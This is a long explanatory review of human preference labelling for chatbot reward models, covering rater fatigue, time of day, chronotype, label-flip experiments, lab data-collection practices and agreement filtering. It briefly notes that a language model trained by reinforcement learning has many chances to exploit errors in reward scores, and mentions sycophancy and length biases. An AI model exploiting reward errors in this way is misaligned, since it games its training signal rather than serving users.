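The nurses' design is the one worth copying for preference data. A company with staggered shifts could send the same pairs at the same hour to raters who had just arrived and to raters about to leave. To test the effect of time of day, the company would have to send each rater comparable pairs at randomly chosen times.

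### Attention over the day and after a lost night

Attention seems to follow a daily pattern. Riley, Esterman and colleagues (2017), in *Time-of-day variation in sustained attentional control*, analysed results from 6,363 people who took an online test of sustained attention at all hours. Accuracy and steadiness were best between 9 and 11 a.m. and then declined through the day, while people's strategy for the test was more stable. If preference labelling follows the same pattern, afternoon labels would be noisier, without a systematic shift in preferences. However, participants chose when to take the test, and those who took it at 9 a.m. may differ from those who took it at 9 p.m.

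Laboratory studies can rule that out by testing the same people repeatedly. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024) kept 13 healthy young adults awake for 39 hours in a "constant routine". Participants stayed propped up in bed in dim light and ate identical snacks every hour, so that changes in light, activity and meals could not explain the results. Every two hours they took a reaction test and then played a game in which they pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump added a dollar of imaginary money but raised the chance that the balloon would burst and they would lose the winnings.

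Attention stayed fairly stable for about the first 16 hours awake, a normal waking day. It then worsened through the night and was poorest in the morning after the missed sleep. Lapses (responses slower than half a second) were significantly more frequent in every session from 19.5 hours awake onwards. A rater who works normal hours after a normal night's sleep would stay within the stable period, unlike one who stays up labelling until 4 a.m. to earn extra money.

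Risk-taking, which is closer to a preference, showed a different pattern. Participants took more risks than usual 5.5 hours after waking, at around midday, and fewer than usual after 29.5 hours awake. These sessions were exactly 24 hours apart, so time of day cannot explain the drop. It must have come from lost sleep, or perhaps from boredom with a game they had played eleven times in between.

The midday peak is doubtful. The participants had also played the game seven times on an ordinary day before the sleepless stretch, and their risk-taking did not vary significantly over that day. It also did not differ between morning and afternoon sessions early in the constant routine, though the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 40 people to detect the difference an earlier study had reported. Other experiments have found that people take more risks after losing sleep, so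 the direction of the effect of sleep loss is uncertain too.

### Tired people with the same tastes

The best evidence on whether sleep changes preferences comes from two experiments on food, reported in *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity* (Kakoschke, Dickinson and Drummond, 2025). In the first, 118 students aimed to sleep 5 to 6 hours a night for one week and 8 to 9 hours for another, in random order with a normal week in between. Wrist monitors measured how much they slept. In the second, 119 young adults recruited through Prolific did the same tasks online, once between 3 and 5 in the afternoon and once between 3 and 5 in the morning.

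Both treatments made people sleepier and less attentive. Lapses on a reaction test rose by about a third after the week of short sleep and by about 40% in the middle of the night. But participants' tastes hardly changed. They rated how much they liked the taste of 40 pictured foods from 1 to 9, and the average rating changed by less than 0.1 points in either experiment, for both healthy and unhealthy foods. The margins of error rule out a change of much more than 0.2 points. When participants picked eight snacks from a grid of sixteen, they chose about as many unhealthy ones as before.

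Repeating the task lowered ratings more than losing sleep did. Students in the first experiment rated the foods about 0.12 points lower the second time they saw them, whichever sleep condition came first, while short sleep lowered ratings by about 0.05 points.

Most of the other results were also null. Neither treatment significantly affected people's ability to hold back a response to food pictures, or their tendency to move towards or away from them. The exception was that people were somewhat more willing at night to take a smaller sum at once instead of waiting for a larger one, when the sums were medium-sized. The change was not significant for small sums, large sums or all sums combined. The paper's abstract reports that people discounted the future more steeply at night, but omits this restriction. The two experiments had so many outcomes that one significant result could easily be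 due to chance.

Rating a picture of a doughnut is more like preference labelling than a reaction test is, because it has no right answer. But it is much easier than comparing two long responses, where a sleepy person may miss an error. The food experiments are therefore good evidence that tiredness does not alter simple tastes, but weak evidence about judgements that require careful reading. Stable averages also don't show that individuals were as consistent when tired as when rested.

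If tiredness only adds lapses, the effect on a developer may be modest. Suppose that rested raters guess on 5% of items and that working in the middle of the night raises this by 40%, to 7%. This is only an illustration, because slow reactions are not the same as guesses. On the original bread pair, where attentive raters choose the better response 69% of the time, rested raters would choose it 68.1% of the time and tired raters 67.7%. The developer could compensate with about 5% more labels.

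### Larks and owls

Averaging across people could partly hide the effect of time of day, because people peak at different times. May and Hasher (2023), in *For Whom (and When) the Time Bell Tolls*, argue that performance depends on whether the hour suits a person's chronotype. Morning types should do best early in the day and evening types later. They call the benefit of a good match the *synchrony effect*.

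Chronotype depends heavily on age. Of 23,725 students at Michigan State University, 31% were evening types, fewer than 8% were morning types and the rest were neutral. About two thirds of people aged 60 and over lean towards mornings. A 9 a.m. shift would therefore suit retired experts better than students.

Many of the effects that May and Hasher review concern alertness. At the wrong time of day, people are worse at sustaining attention, remember less and are more easily distracted. We would expect these effects to add noise to preference labels, because a rater who loses their place in a long response could err in favour of either response.

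Time of day can also affect what people base their judgements on, which could shift labels systematically. In one experiment, information that invited a stereotype made people more likely to return a guilty verdict at their off-peak time but not at their peak. In another, older adults judging a painkiller advertisement responded to strong arguments at their best time of day and to irrelevant details, such as attractive images, at their worst. Young adults at off-peak times were also less likely to distinguish independent product reviews from the producer's own. Off-peak raters might similarly reward a confident tone and a tidy layout, and so choose the long list in the bread example more often.

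Mood might also affect which answers raters prefer. For example, a rater in a good mood might like a cheerful answer more. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which proposes considering annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning work, reviews research in which positive mood rose and fell with energy over the day, while negative mood in students stayed stable. This research did not test whether daily changes in mood alter judgements.

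The synchrony effect is less dependable than May and Hasher's account suggests. *Chronotype and synchrony effects in human cognitive performance* (Chauhan, Vanova and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found evidence of it in fewer than half of the studies of adults aged 18 to 45 (29 of 64), even though many of the studies it reviewed used several tasks and so had several chances of a positive result. The evidence for older adults is more consistent (10 of 12 studies) but comes from far fewer studies. Both counts give small studies the same weight as large ones.

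*Exploring synchrony effects in performance on tasks involving cognitive inhibition* (2023) tested young adults online at various times of day on suppressing a response, controlling distraction and switching between tasks. May and Hasher expect abilities of this kind to suffer most at the wrong time of day. The researchers found no sign that the best time depended on chronotype.

May and Hasher argue that study design can generally explain null results. Many studies include neutral types, who when young seem to vary little over the day, or let people choose when to take part, or compare sessions only an hour or two apart. These are reasonable explanations for a missing effect in a laboratory, but they give less support to the expectation that the effect matters in practice, because most young raters are neutral types and many choose their own hours.

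Measuring chronotype biologically has produced a stronger result, but in very few people. *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making* (Ingram, Ay and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which students did a puzzle task on which they could cheat, either in the morning or later in the day. Among 72 students classed as larks or owls by questionnaire, cheating did not depend significantly on whether the time of day suited their chronotype. The researchers then classified 24 students by the activity of clock genes in their hair follicles. The larks in this group cheated about three times as much in the evening as in the morning, while the owls, of whom there were only eight, tended the other way. Poor sleep made no difference to cheating in the study.

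Cheating matters to companies that pay by the item, since a rater can earn more by clicking at random. A company could realistically give its raters a questionnaire, but that measure showed no link to cheating. It would struggle to collect hair samples from them.

If off-peak raters do favour polish over accuracy, spreading the work evenly over the day would not cancel the error, because owls in the morning and larks in the evening would both favour polish. The size of the shift would depend on how many raters were working off-peak. If, hypothetically, being off-peak made someone ten percentage points more likely to choose a polished but wrong response, the overall shift with the mix of students at Michigan State would be 3.1 points if everyone worked early in the morning and less than 0.8 if everyone worked in the early evening. For raters over 60 the pattern would reverse, with a shift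 of about 7 points in the evening. This difference is a reason to let raters choose their hours, as those who worked on *Aya Model* did.

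## Training reward models on altered labels

A reward model might still learn much the same scores even if tired raters or a badly worded instruction add errors to the labels. Researchers test this by deliberately changing some labels in an existing preference dataset and comparing models trained on the altered and original versions. None of the experiments below used labels known to come from tired raters, so they show how a chosen amount of error affects a model but not how much error tiredness causes.

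Most of the experiments flip labels, recording the rejected response as the preferred one. *How Humans Help LLMs* lists exhaustion as one cause of poor labels and models carelessness as random guessing. Guessing does the same damage as flipping half as many labels. In the earlier illustration, working in the middle of the night raised guessing from 5% to 7% of items, which amounts to one extra flip per hundred labels, far fewer than in the experiments.

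### Flips at random

Wu, whose human experiment on choice blindness appears above, also trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels, then trained two kinds of reward model at each level: DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Both are small by current standards. Wu tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

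The test used two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model scores the rater's chosen response higher. The *reward margin* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over all pairs. According to curves fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy was about 67% with no labels flipped. It was only 0.9 points lower with 10% flipped, 2.5 points lower with 20% and 4.5 points lower with 30%. It fell to chance at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

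A made-up test set of four pairs shows how the two measures can separate:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Mean margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Some labels flipped | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 75% |

The margin has halved, but accuracy changes only when a pair crosses zero, and none has.

Accuracy can also hide changes in the model's preferences, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's preference differed from the original model's on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This means about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The flips may not have caused all of these changes, since retraining on slightly different data probably changes the preference on some close pairs regardless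 of the labels.

A developer who watched only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of damage. Wu was able to detect flips in as few as 10% of labels by comparing several models trained on the flipped labels with several trained on the originals, but a developer rarely has an undamaged set to compare with. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

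### How bad is a smaller margin?

Even a perfectly trained reward model would shrink its scores when labels are flipped, so the halved margin is less serious than it sounds. Random flips follow the earlier formula for guessing, with $q$ as the share of labels left alone. At 16.3% flips, the bread pair's gap of 0.8 should fall to about 0.5, and a gap of 3 should fall to 1.4. At 25% flips, every gap should be half its original size or less. DeBERTa's result is roughly what we would expect from a model correctly fitted to unreliable labels, while Gemma's scores shrank more slowly than the noise warranted.

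A developer could offset a proportional shrinkage by lowering the penalty $\lambda$, but no setting restores a changed ranking.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) is the usual source for the more reassuring view that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. Shen et al. randomly flipped labels in four datasets and trained four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance "remains unaffected" until 30–40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

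"Unaffected" overstates the result. A model that drops from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy, but it has lost 7 of its 20 points above chance. On Anthropic's data, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept only 78.9% of its accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the 350-million-parameter model. This does not fit Wu's suggestion that larger models may tolerate more noise, which is based on only two models. A version of Llama 2 already trained for chat kept 92.7%, but its developers had used part of the same dataset.

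The two papers largely agree on the facts. Wu's figures imply that DeBERTa kept about 93% of its accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped, which is near the top of the range that Shen and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues also saw the shrinking margin that Wu describes, as their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% when more labels were flipped. For one model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been overconfident. Shen and colleagues emphasise that most rankings survive, while Wu emphasises that the scores behind them carry less information.

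Random flips had one effect that resembles a systematic shift, which was to strengthen the correlation between the model's scores and response length. This correlation was 0.16 in Wu's original model. It rose to 0.29 at 30% flips and 0.39 at 50%, although labels flipped at 50% could not have taught the model anything about length. Label noise may therefore make a reward model rely more on simple features of the text.

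### The errors already in the data

These flips add to errors already in the data, and estimates of those errors vary widely. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check 100 random pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. The checkers judged 13 to be mislabelled and 18 to be ties. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in the full dataset at 39%. Wu assumes 10–15%.

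Randomly flipping a label corrects it if it was already wrong, so the same number of flips adds fewer errors to a dataset that already has many. If 13% of labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 10% at random would raise the total to 20.4%, an increase of 7.4 percentage points. If 39% were wrong, the total would rise to 41.2%, an increase of only 2.2 points, although the chart would show the same dose in both cases. The same amount of fatigue could therefore affect a dataset with cleaner labels more, although that dataset would start with fewer errors.

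### Flipping the closest pairs

Wu also flipped labels selectively, choosing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins in one condition and the 30% with the largest in another. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips, 23% after the large-margin flips, and 20% after flipping a random 30% of labels.

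This could matter for fatigue and wording, because both plausibly affect close calls most. Participants in the kidney experiments wavered mainly on hard choices, and the gap between response positions in HelpSteer2-Preference came mostly from slight preferences. If tired raters also err mainly on close pairs, their errors would fall where Wu found flipped labels to be most harmful, but nobody has shown that tired raters err this way.

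The result does not apply directly to raters who guess on close calls, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas guessing would reverse only half. The model would then learn nothing from those pairs, rather than learning the opposite of what raters thought.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry formula. Flipping a pair on which raters split 52 to 48 changes the log-odds by only 0.16, while flipping one on which they split 95 to 5 changes them by 5.9, so flipping clear pairs should do more harm. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most of what a reward model learns, but a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger adjustment during training. Perhaps many pairs with small margins had differences that were clear to people but that a small model struggled to detect. Flipping those pairs would then reverse real information.

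Earlier work gives mixed support. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a model trained on only the strongest preferences quickly fitted them by learning surface patterns, which suggests that less obvious pairs teach something extra. It also reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model worse. When the researchers flipped labels that their method had identified as incorrect, the model improved. The harm from flipping a weak pair evidently depends on whether its label was right, so the experiment needs repeating with pairs that several people have judged to be close.

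### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Wu tested the reward models by having them select responses. Another language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses.

When the original model picked from 64 responses, this score was 0.335 higher than for a response taken at random. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and at 50% it was roughly zero. But every corrupted model, including the one trained on 50% flipped labels, kept giving its own pick a higher score as the number of responses increased.

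Picking the highest score would make scores appear to rise even if they were meaningless, because the highest of 64 random numbers is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. We would also expect no real gain at 50%, where the labels are pure chance. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether it is selecting better text.

The decline between those extremes is more informative. Picking the highest-scoring response depends only on the ranking, so smaller gaps between scores would not alone have reduced the gain. Random flips must also have changed which responses ranked first. However, the original model was in effect used to score its own choices, which inflated its result, and its scores matched raters' preferences on only about two thirds of test pairs. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, in which a language model would have many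 more chances to exploit errors in the scores.

### Errors that depend on the text

Fatigue would probably cause more errors on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that long responses are harder to rate and so may lead to more mistakes. They used a program to flip labels based on features of each pair, including the lengths of the responses and the difference between them. They then trained language models directly on the pairs with DPO. They measured accuracy by comparing the scores implied by the trained model with unaltered test labels. They also had another language model compare the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from, where a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

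These are the results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data:

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
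| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only five points, but the trained model went from usually beating its starting point to usually losing to it. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% brought accuracy close to chance but barely changed the win rate. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the finished model's performance. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal on HH_Golden partly to its chosen and rejected responses coming from distinct distributions. A model could then learn to imitate the wrong source from a few flipped labels. Ordinary preference data, which pairs answers from similar models, should be less sensitive to flipped labels.

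The table has no condition with random flips at the same rates, so it does not show that these flips are worse than random ones. When Shen and colleagues trained a similarly sized model on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped at random, it kept 95% of its accuracy, compared with 81% here, but the training method and the selection of pairs also differed.

Xu and colleagues' method estimates from length how likely each label is to be wrong. It reached 70.8% accuracy on UltraFeedback even after a program flipped 40% of the labels, because the text gave clues to which ones were flipped. Errors from a rater's tenth hour of work can't be detected this way unless they also correlate with something in the text.

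Errors tied to content can do less harm than random ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained programs on simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The program learned to balance the pole from an AI judge that gave the wrong preference 45.8% of the time, but failed completely when errors at the same rate were random. Random errors at that rate make all comparisons less reliable, but when a judge's errors cluster, the comparisons that matter most can stay mostly correct. Balancing a pole has one clear goal, so this result is only weak evidence about chatbots.

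### Labels altered in one direction

Few experiments run the most relevant test, which would shift labels towards one kind of response, as a tired rater's taste for long lists might. The "systematic" errors that barely hurt a reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* did not favour either response. The researchers moved each affected label one step up or down the preference scale with equal probability, which could turn a slight preference into a tie or a strong one but never reverse it. When they instead replaced 25% of the labels with random points on the scale, which they suggest could represent fatigue, the reward model's score on a standard test fell from 0.843 to 0.804. Replacing 50% lowered it to 0.757. Only about three in seven replacements would reverse a preference, so these rates correspond to flipping roughly 11% and 21% of the labels.

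Min and colleagues altered labels in one direction, flipping 6.56% of 15,000 labels to favour longer responses and, in a separate experiment, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They aimed to find the altered labels rather than measure the harm to a finished chatbot, so they estimated how much each label had worsened the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted comparisons. By this estimate, an altered label looked more suspicious than an unaltered one 80% of the time in the length experiment and 71% of the time in the sycophancy experiment.

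The method also worked on real labels. Of the 100 original labels it ranked as most suspect for length bias, people judged 47 to be wrong, compared with the 13 in the random sample. But the method needs trusted comparisons that are free of the bias being tested, and when the researchers took these from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. To look for a bias caused by fatigue, a developer would need comparisons from rested raters on similar prompts.

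Another of their experiments is closer to a wording effect. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who agreed on how correct, coherent, complex and verbose each response was, but gave these qualities different weights. Two raters who read "helpful" differently might disagree in the same way. Adjusting the non-expert's weights raised the share of training labels that matched the expert's by 15.8 percentage points, but raised the reward model's accuracy on the expert's labels by only 2.2 points. That suggests a good deal of disagreement about priorities may lower a reward model's accuracy only slightly, although the expert had labelled just 432 pairs, too few to measure a change of that size precisely.

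Accuracy would be even less useful for detecting a shared bias in practice. The experiments above measured it against labels the researchers had left unaltered or taken from a simulated expert, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels. If tired raters favour long lists in both, a reward model that learns to favour long lists will have higher accuracy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* describes a way to test for such biases by changing one feature of a response, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and comparing the model's preference with people's. The researchers also added training pairs in which the padded version loses, to counteract the bias.

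Even fewer experiments keep track of real raters. *PrefMoE* (2026) used labels from 100 crowdworkers and varied how many of them contributed, but the task was simulated movement, and the extra label flips did not depend on who had given the label. No one has yet run the comparison that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse theoretically, between reward models trained with and without labels from raters in an altered state. A developer with timestamps and rater identities could approximate it by assigning pairs to hours at random, then training one model on labels from the first hour of each shift and another on the same number of labels from the last hour. The developer could then test both models on labels from rested raters.

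## What labs and dataset builders measure and control

Developers publish a fair amount about whom they hire to compare responses and how they combine the labels, but much less about when those people work, for how long, and how each pair appears on screen. Lambert describes preference collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Contracts with labelling companies often forbid publication by default. If a paper doesn't mention rest breaks, raters may still have had them, but outsiders can't check.

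### Raters and instructions in 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. To select them, OpenAI had candidates flag sensitive text and rank responses, then checked how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and an average of six out of seven, though the final choice was subjective.

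Screening of this kind shows how someone performs on one occasion. It also may not have raised agreement between raters. The second group of InstructGPT raters came from the same suppliers and never took the test, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group did. This is weak evidence against screening, because OpenAI also screened for sensitivity to harm, which agreement does not measure.

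OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore have chosen different responses to the same prompt at the two stages without being tired or changing their mind. OpenAI also stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how people might use it. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content.

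Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. It picked its regular raters by reading their conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter them by label quality. It told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with broken links.

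About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, where pay is usually by the task, so a slow chatbot lowers a rater's hourly earnings. Anthropic raised the pay for some tasks because raters had a way to report that certain models took longer to respond. This is a rare documented case of a developer adjusting working conditions during preference collection.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main account of its data collection mentions repeated comparisons, session length, breaks or hours of work, or explains how the tool chose which response to show first. OpenAI's tool did track some timing, since a screenshot shows a running total of time. Anthropic's labels would be a poor record of change over time in any case, because the company replaced the models being judged roughly every week for about five weeks, and its pool of raters also changed during the project.

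### How NVIDIA combines several labels

NVIDIA's HelpSteer papers describe in more detail how a developer turns several people's labels into one. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had Scale AI send each pair of responses to three to five people, who worked independently. After scoring each response, raters chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), and gave a reason. The researchers did not offer a tie option, so that raters would look harder for differences, but raters could skip a pair or say that neither response was valid.

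The researchers then kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. If those three spanned more than two points, they discarded the pair. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. Of those that remained, 22% had a rounded average of zero, and the researchers also left these out of training, leaving 7,118 pairs.

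For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to a much larger project with more than 6,400 raters. Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and the company Translated managed those for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and coding raters needed experience as software engineers. Raters could search the web but could not use language models. If any rater said neither response was valid, the researchers removed the pair.

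The average preference in HelpSteer3-Preference is −0.003, which the researchers interpret as low position bias. But leans in opposite directions nearly cancel out in this average. Coding pairs average −0.128, in favour of Response 1, while the other three groups average between 0.023 and 0.042, in favour of Response 2. With 8,857 coding pairs, −0.128 is about six standard errors from zero. The coding lean is still small, and it could mean only that better models wrote Response 1 more often.

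The label distributions also differ, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Preferences peak near −2 and 2 for general, science and coding prompts, but near zero for multilingual prompts. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may train raters to express stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI's raters also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, which peaks near zero, and the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT but peak near −2 and 2.

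The two papers' sections on data collection don't mention repeated pairs, session length, breaks or hours of work, or say that the tool randomised which response came first. Both papers suggest that the leans towards one position may come from uneven placement of models, so the researchers probably did not balance the order strictly.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a research project at Amazon, gives a fuller account of working conditions, though it was not collecting data to train a chatbot. The researchers had 32 professional annotators make 4,200 judgements on response pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data. Each annotator worked through 100 pairs at a time, in ten batches of ten, and could stop after any batch and return later. The researchers shuffled the pairs within each batch and varied the order of the two responses between annotators. They timed every judgement, and the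 average was 57 seconds, excluding long pauses. They did not repeat any pairs after a delay or survey annotators about their workload, and they acknowledge both omissions.

### An agreement score that random clicking could reach

Keeping only the labels that agree best produces high agreement almost regardless of how the raters behave. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and removing pairs whose labels were still widely spread raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose labels averaged zero raised it further, to 0.878.

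Suppose five people click at random on the six options. Three options favour each response, so at least three of the five labels must favour the same one. Labels on the same side are never more than two points apart, so the rule would not discard a single pair. I.e. the filter would keep 100% of the data from raters who had read nothing. The weighted kappa of the labels it kept would be about 0.89:

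| Random raters per pair | Pairs kept | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.89 |

The published kappa for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890, calculated after filtering. Reward models trained on the dataset's labels did well on independent tests, which shows that its raters were not clicking at random, but the filtered kappa does not show this. The raw kappa of 0.489 for the earlier dataset is much more informative, because random clicking would give a raw kappa of zero. A developer who wants to know whether agreement falls late in a shift should therefore calculate kappa before filtering.

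### When every rater makes the same mistake

Asking several people to judge each pair works well against isolated slips. It fails when most of them make the same mistake, and filtering for agreement can then remove the correct label. Suppose four raters compare the bread responses on NVIDIA's scale, where negative numbers favour the short, correct Response A and positive numbers favour the long list with the boiling water:

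| Who misses the boiling water | Labels | Labels kept | Recorded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | −2, −2, −1, 2 | −2, −2, −1 | A is better (−2) |
| Three raters | −2, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | B is slightly better (1) |
| All four | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | B is slightly better (1) |

In the middle row, the rule discards the only rater who noticed the error. The last two rows would both pass as good data because their remaining labels differ by at most one point.

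Adding raters can make this worse. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of missing the error, a majority of five will be wrong 16% of the time. If tiredness raises each rater's chance to 60%, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than using a single tired rater.

Sending the same pairs to fresh and tired raters, as in the staggered-shift test suggested earlier, can reveal a change in labeling that tired raters share. The comparison must use unfiltered labels, because the filter would treat the smaller group as outliers.

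### Known answers, repeats and swapped sides

Many quality checks assess raters individually. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course on applying survey methods to labelling, recommends that raters pass a set of items with known answers before they start. This catches people who have misunderstood the task, but it tests them when they are fresh, so a developer worried about fatigue would need to hide such items throughout the session.

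Known-answer items also underestimate the damage done when tired annotators become less sensitive to differences between responses. This mostly affects close calls, but a preference pair has a known answer only if one response is clearly better. Small checks also miss many annotators who guess. With 20 known-answer items, someone who guesses on a fifth of them will get at least 18 right about two thirds of the time.

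Hidden repeats, in which a rater sees the same comparison again without being told, do not require a correct answer, so they work on matters of taste. They do not catch raters who consistently apply the same bad rule. Swapping the two responses in some of the repeats can also reveal a habit of choosing by position. Randomizing the order of the responses balances out such habits on average but does not identify which raters have them.

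### Session limits and pilot tests of wording

A limit on session length should reduce errors that build up during a shift, but the work logs described earlier don't show what the limit should be. A limit also doesn't help someone who starts labelling after a full day's work elsewhere. And shorter sessions mean more session starts, which is when the translation raters described earlier relied most on their previous score.

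Eckman and colleagues recommend testing the wording of instructions on a few raters first. They also advise developers to put definitions on the screen instead of behind a link, and to avoid questions that ask two things at once. Anthropic's request for the more "helpful and honest" response combines two questions. In the bread example, a rater could find the long list more helpful and the short answer more honest. During a pilot, a rater would probably soon ask which matters more.

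A small pilot cannot measure a small shift, though. Suppose two wordings differ by three percentage points in how often raters choose the longer response. Each wording would need about 2,200 labels for the difference to reach two standard errors, even if the labels were independent. A pilot of any size also cannot determine which wording matches what the developer wants.

### What 5,000 repeats would buy

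Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons with one label each and adds 5,000 hidden repeats. At the 57 seconds per judgement that He and colleagues measured, the repeats would add 79 hours to about 1,580. For pairs of long stories that take 5.2 minutes each, they would add 433 hours. Lambert gives roughly $500,000 as an example of a smaller data contract, and 5% of that is $25,000. A developer with a fixed budget could make room for the repeats by collecting 5,000 fewer new comparisons, which would widen the margins of error by less than 3%.

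What the developer learns depends on when the repeats appear. The table assumes that raters repeat 75% of their labels, and counts a difference as detectable if it reaches two standard errors:

| Labels used | Question | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 repeats at any time | How often do raters repeat themselves? | 1.2 points (margin of error) |
| 2,500 repeats at the same stage of a shift and 2,500 at different stages | Are raters less consistent when the stage changes? | 2.4 points |
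| 5,000 pairs labelled once early and once late | Do late labels favour longer responses? | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 ordinary labels, assigned at random to early or late | Do late labels favour longer responses? | 0.6 points |

The second row is a blunter test than it looks. If tiredness changes the chance that a rater chooses Response A from $p_{\text{rested}}$ to $p_{\text{tired}}$, the repeat rate falls by

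$$(p_{\text{rested}} - p_{\text{tired}})^2$$

when the rater's state changes between the two showings. A drop of 2.4 points in the repeat rate therefore requires a shift of about 16 points in the underlying preferences. A 3-point shift would lower the repeat rate by less than a tenth of a point, which no realistic number of repeats would detect.

The last row needs no repeats at all. It requires only timestamps, rater identities and random assignment of pairs, with each rater contributing both early and late labels so that the comparison isn't between different people. So if the worry is a systematic shift, good records are worth more than repeats and cost almost nothing. Repeats are the better tool for measuring how noisy the labels are. (All of these figures treat labels as independent. Labels from the same rater or shift are not, so the real margins would be wider.)

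Repeats can also identify unreliable individuals, but only if each person supplies many labels. If 20 people supplied all 100,000 labels and 5% were repeats, each person would have 250 repeats, enough to estimate a repeat rate of 80% to within about five points. The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference contributed roughly 20 to 30 labels each to the published pairs, on average. At the same 5% share, each would have one or two repeats, too few to judge any one person's reliability.

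### Paying raters for consistency

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares hidden repeats with the more usual practice of having an expert check some of a rater's work. In its model, a rater takes care over a share $\eta$ of the items and guesses on the rest. The chances of matching the expert and of matching their own earlier label are

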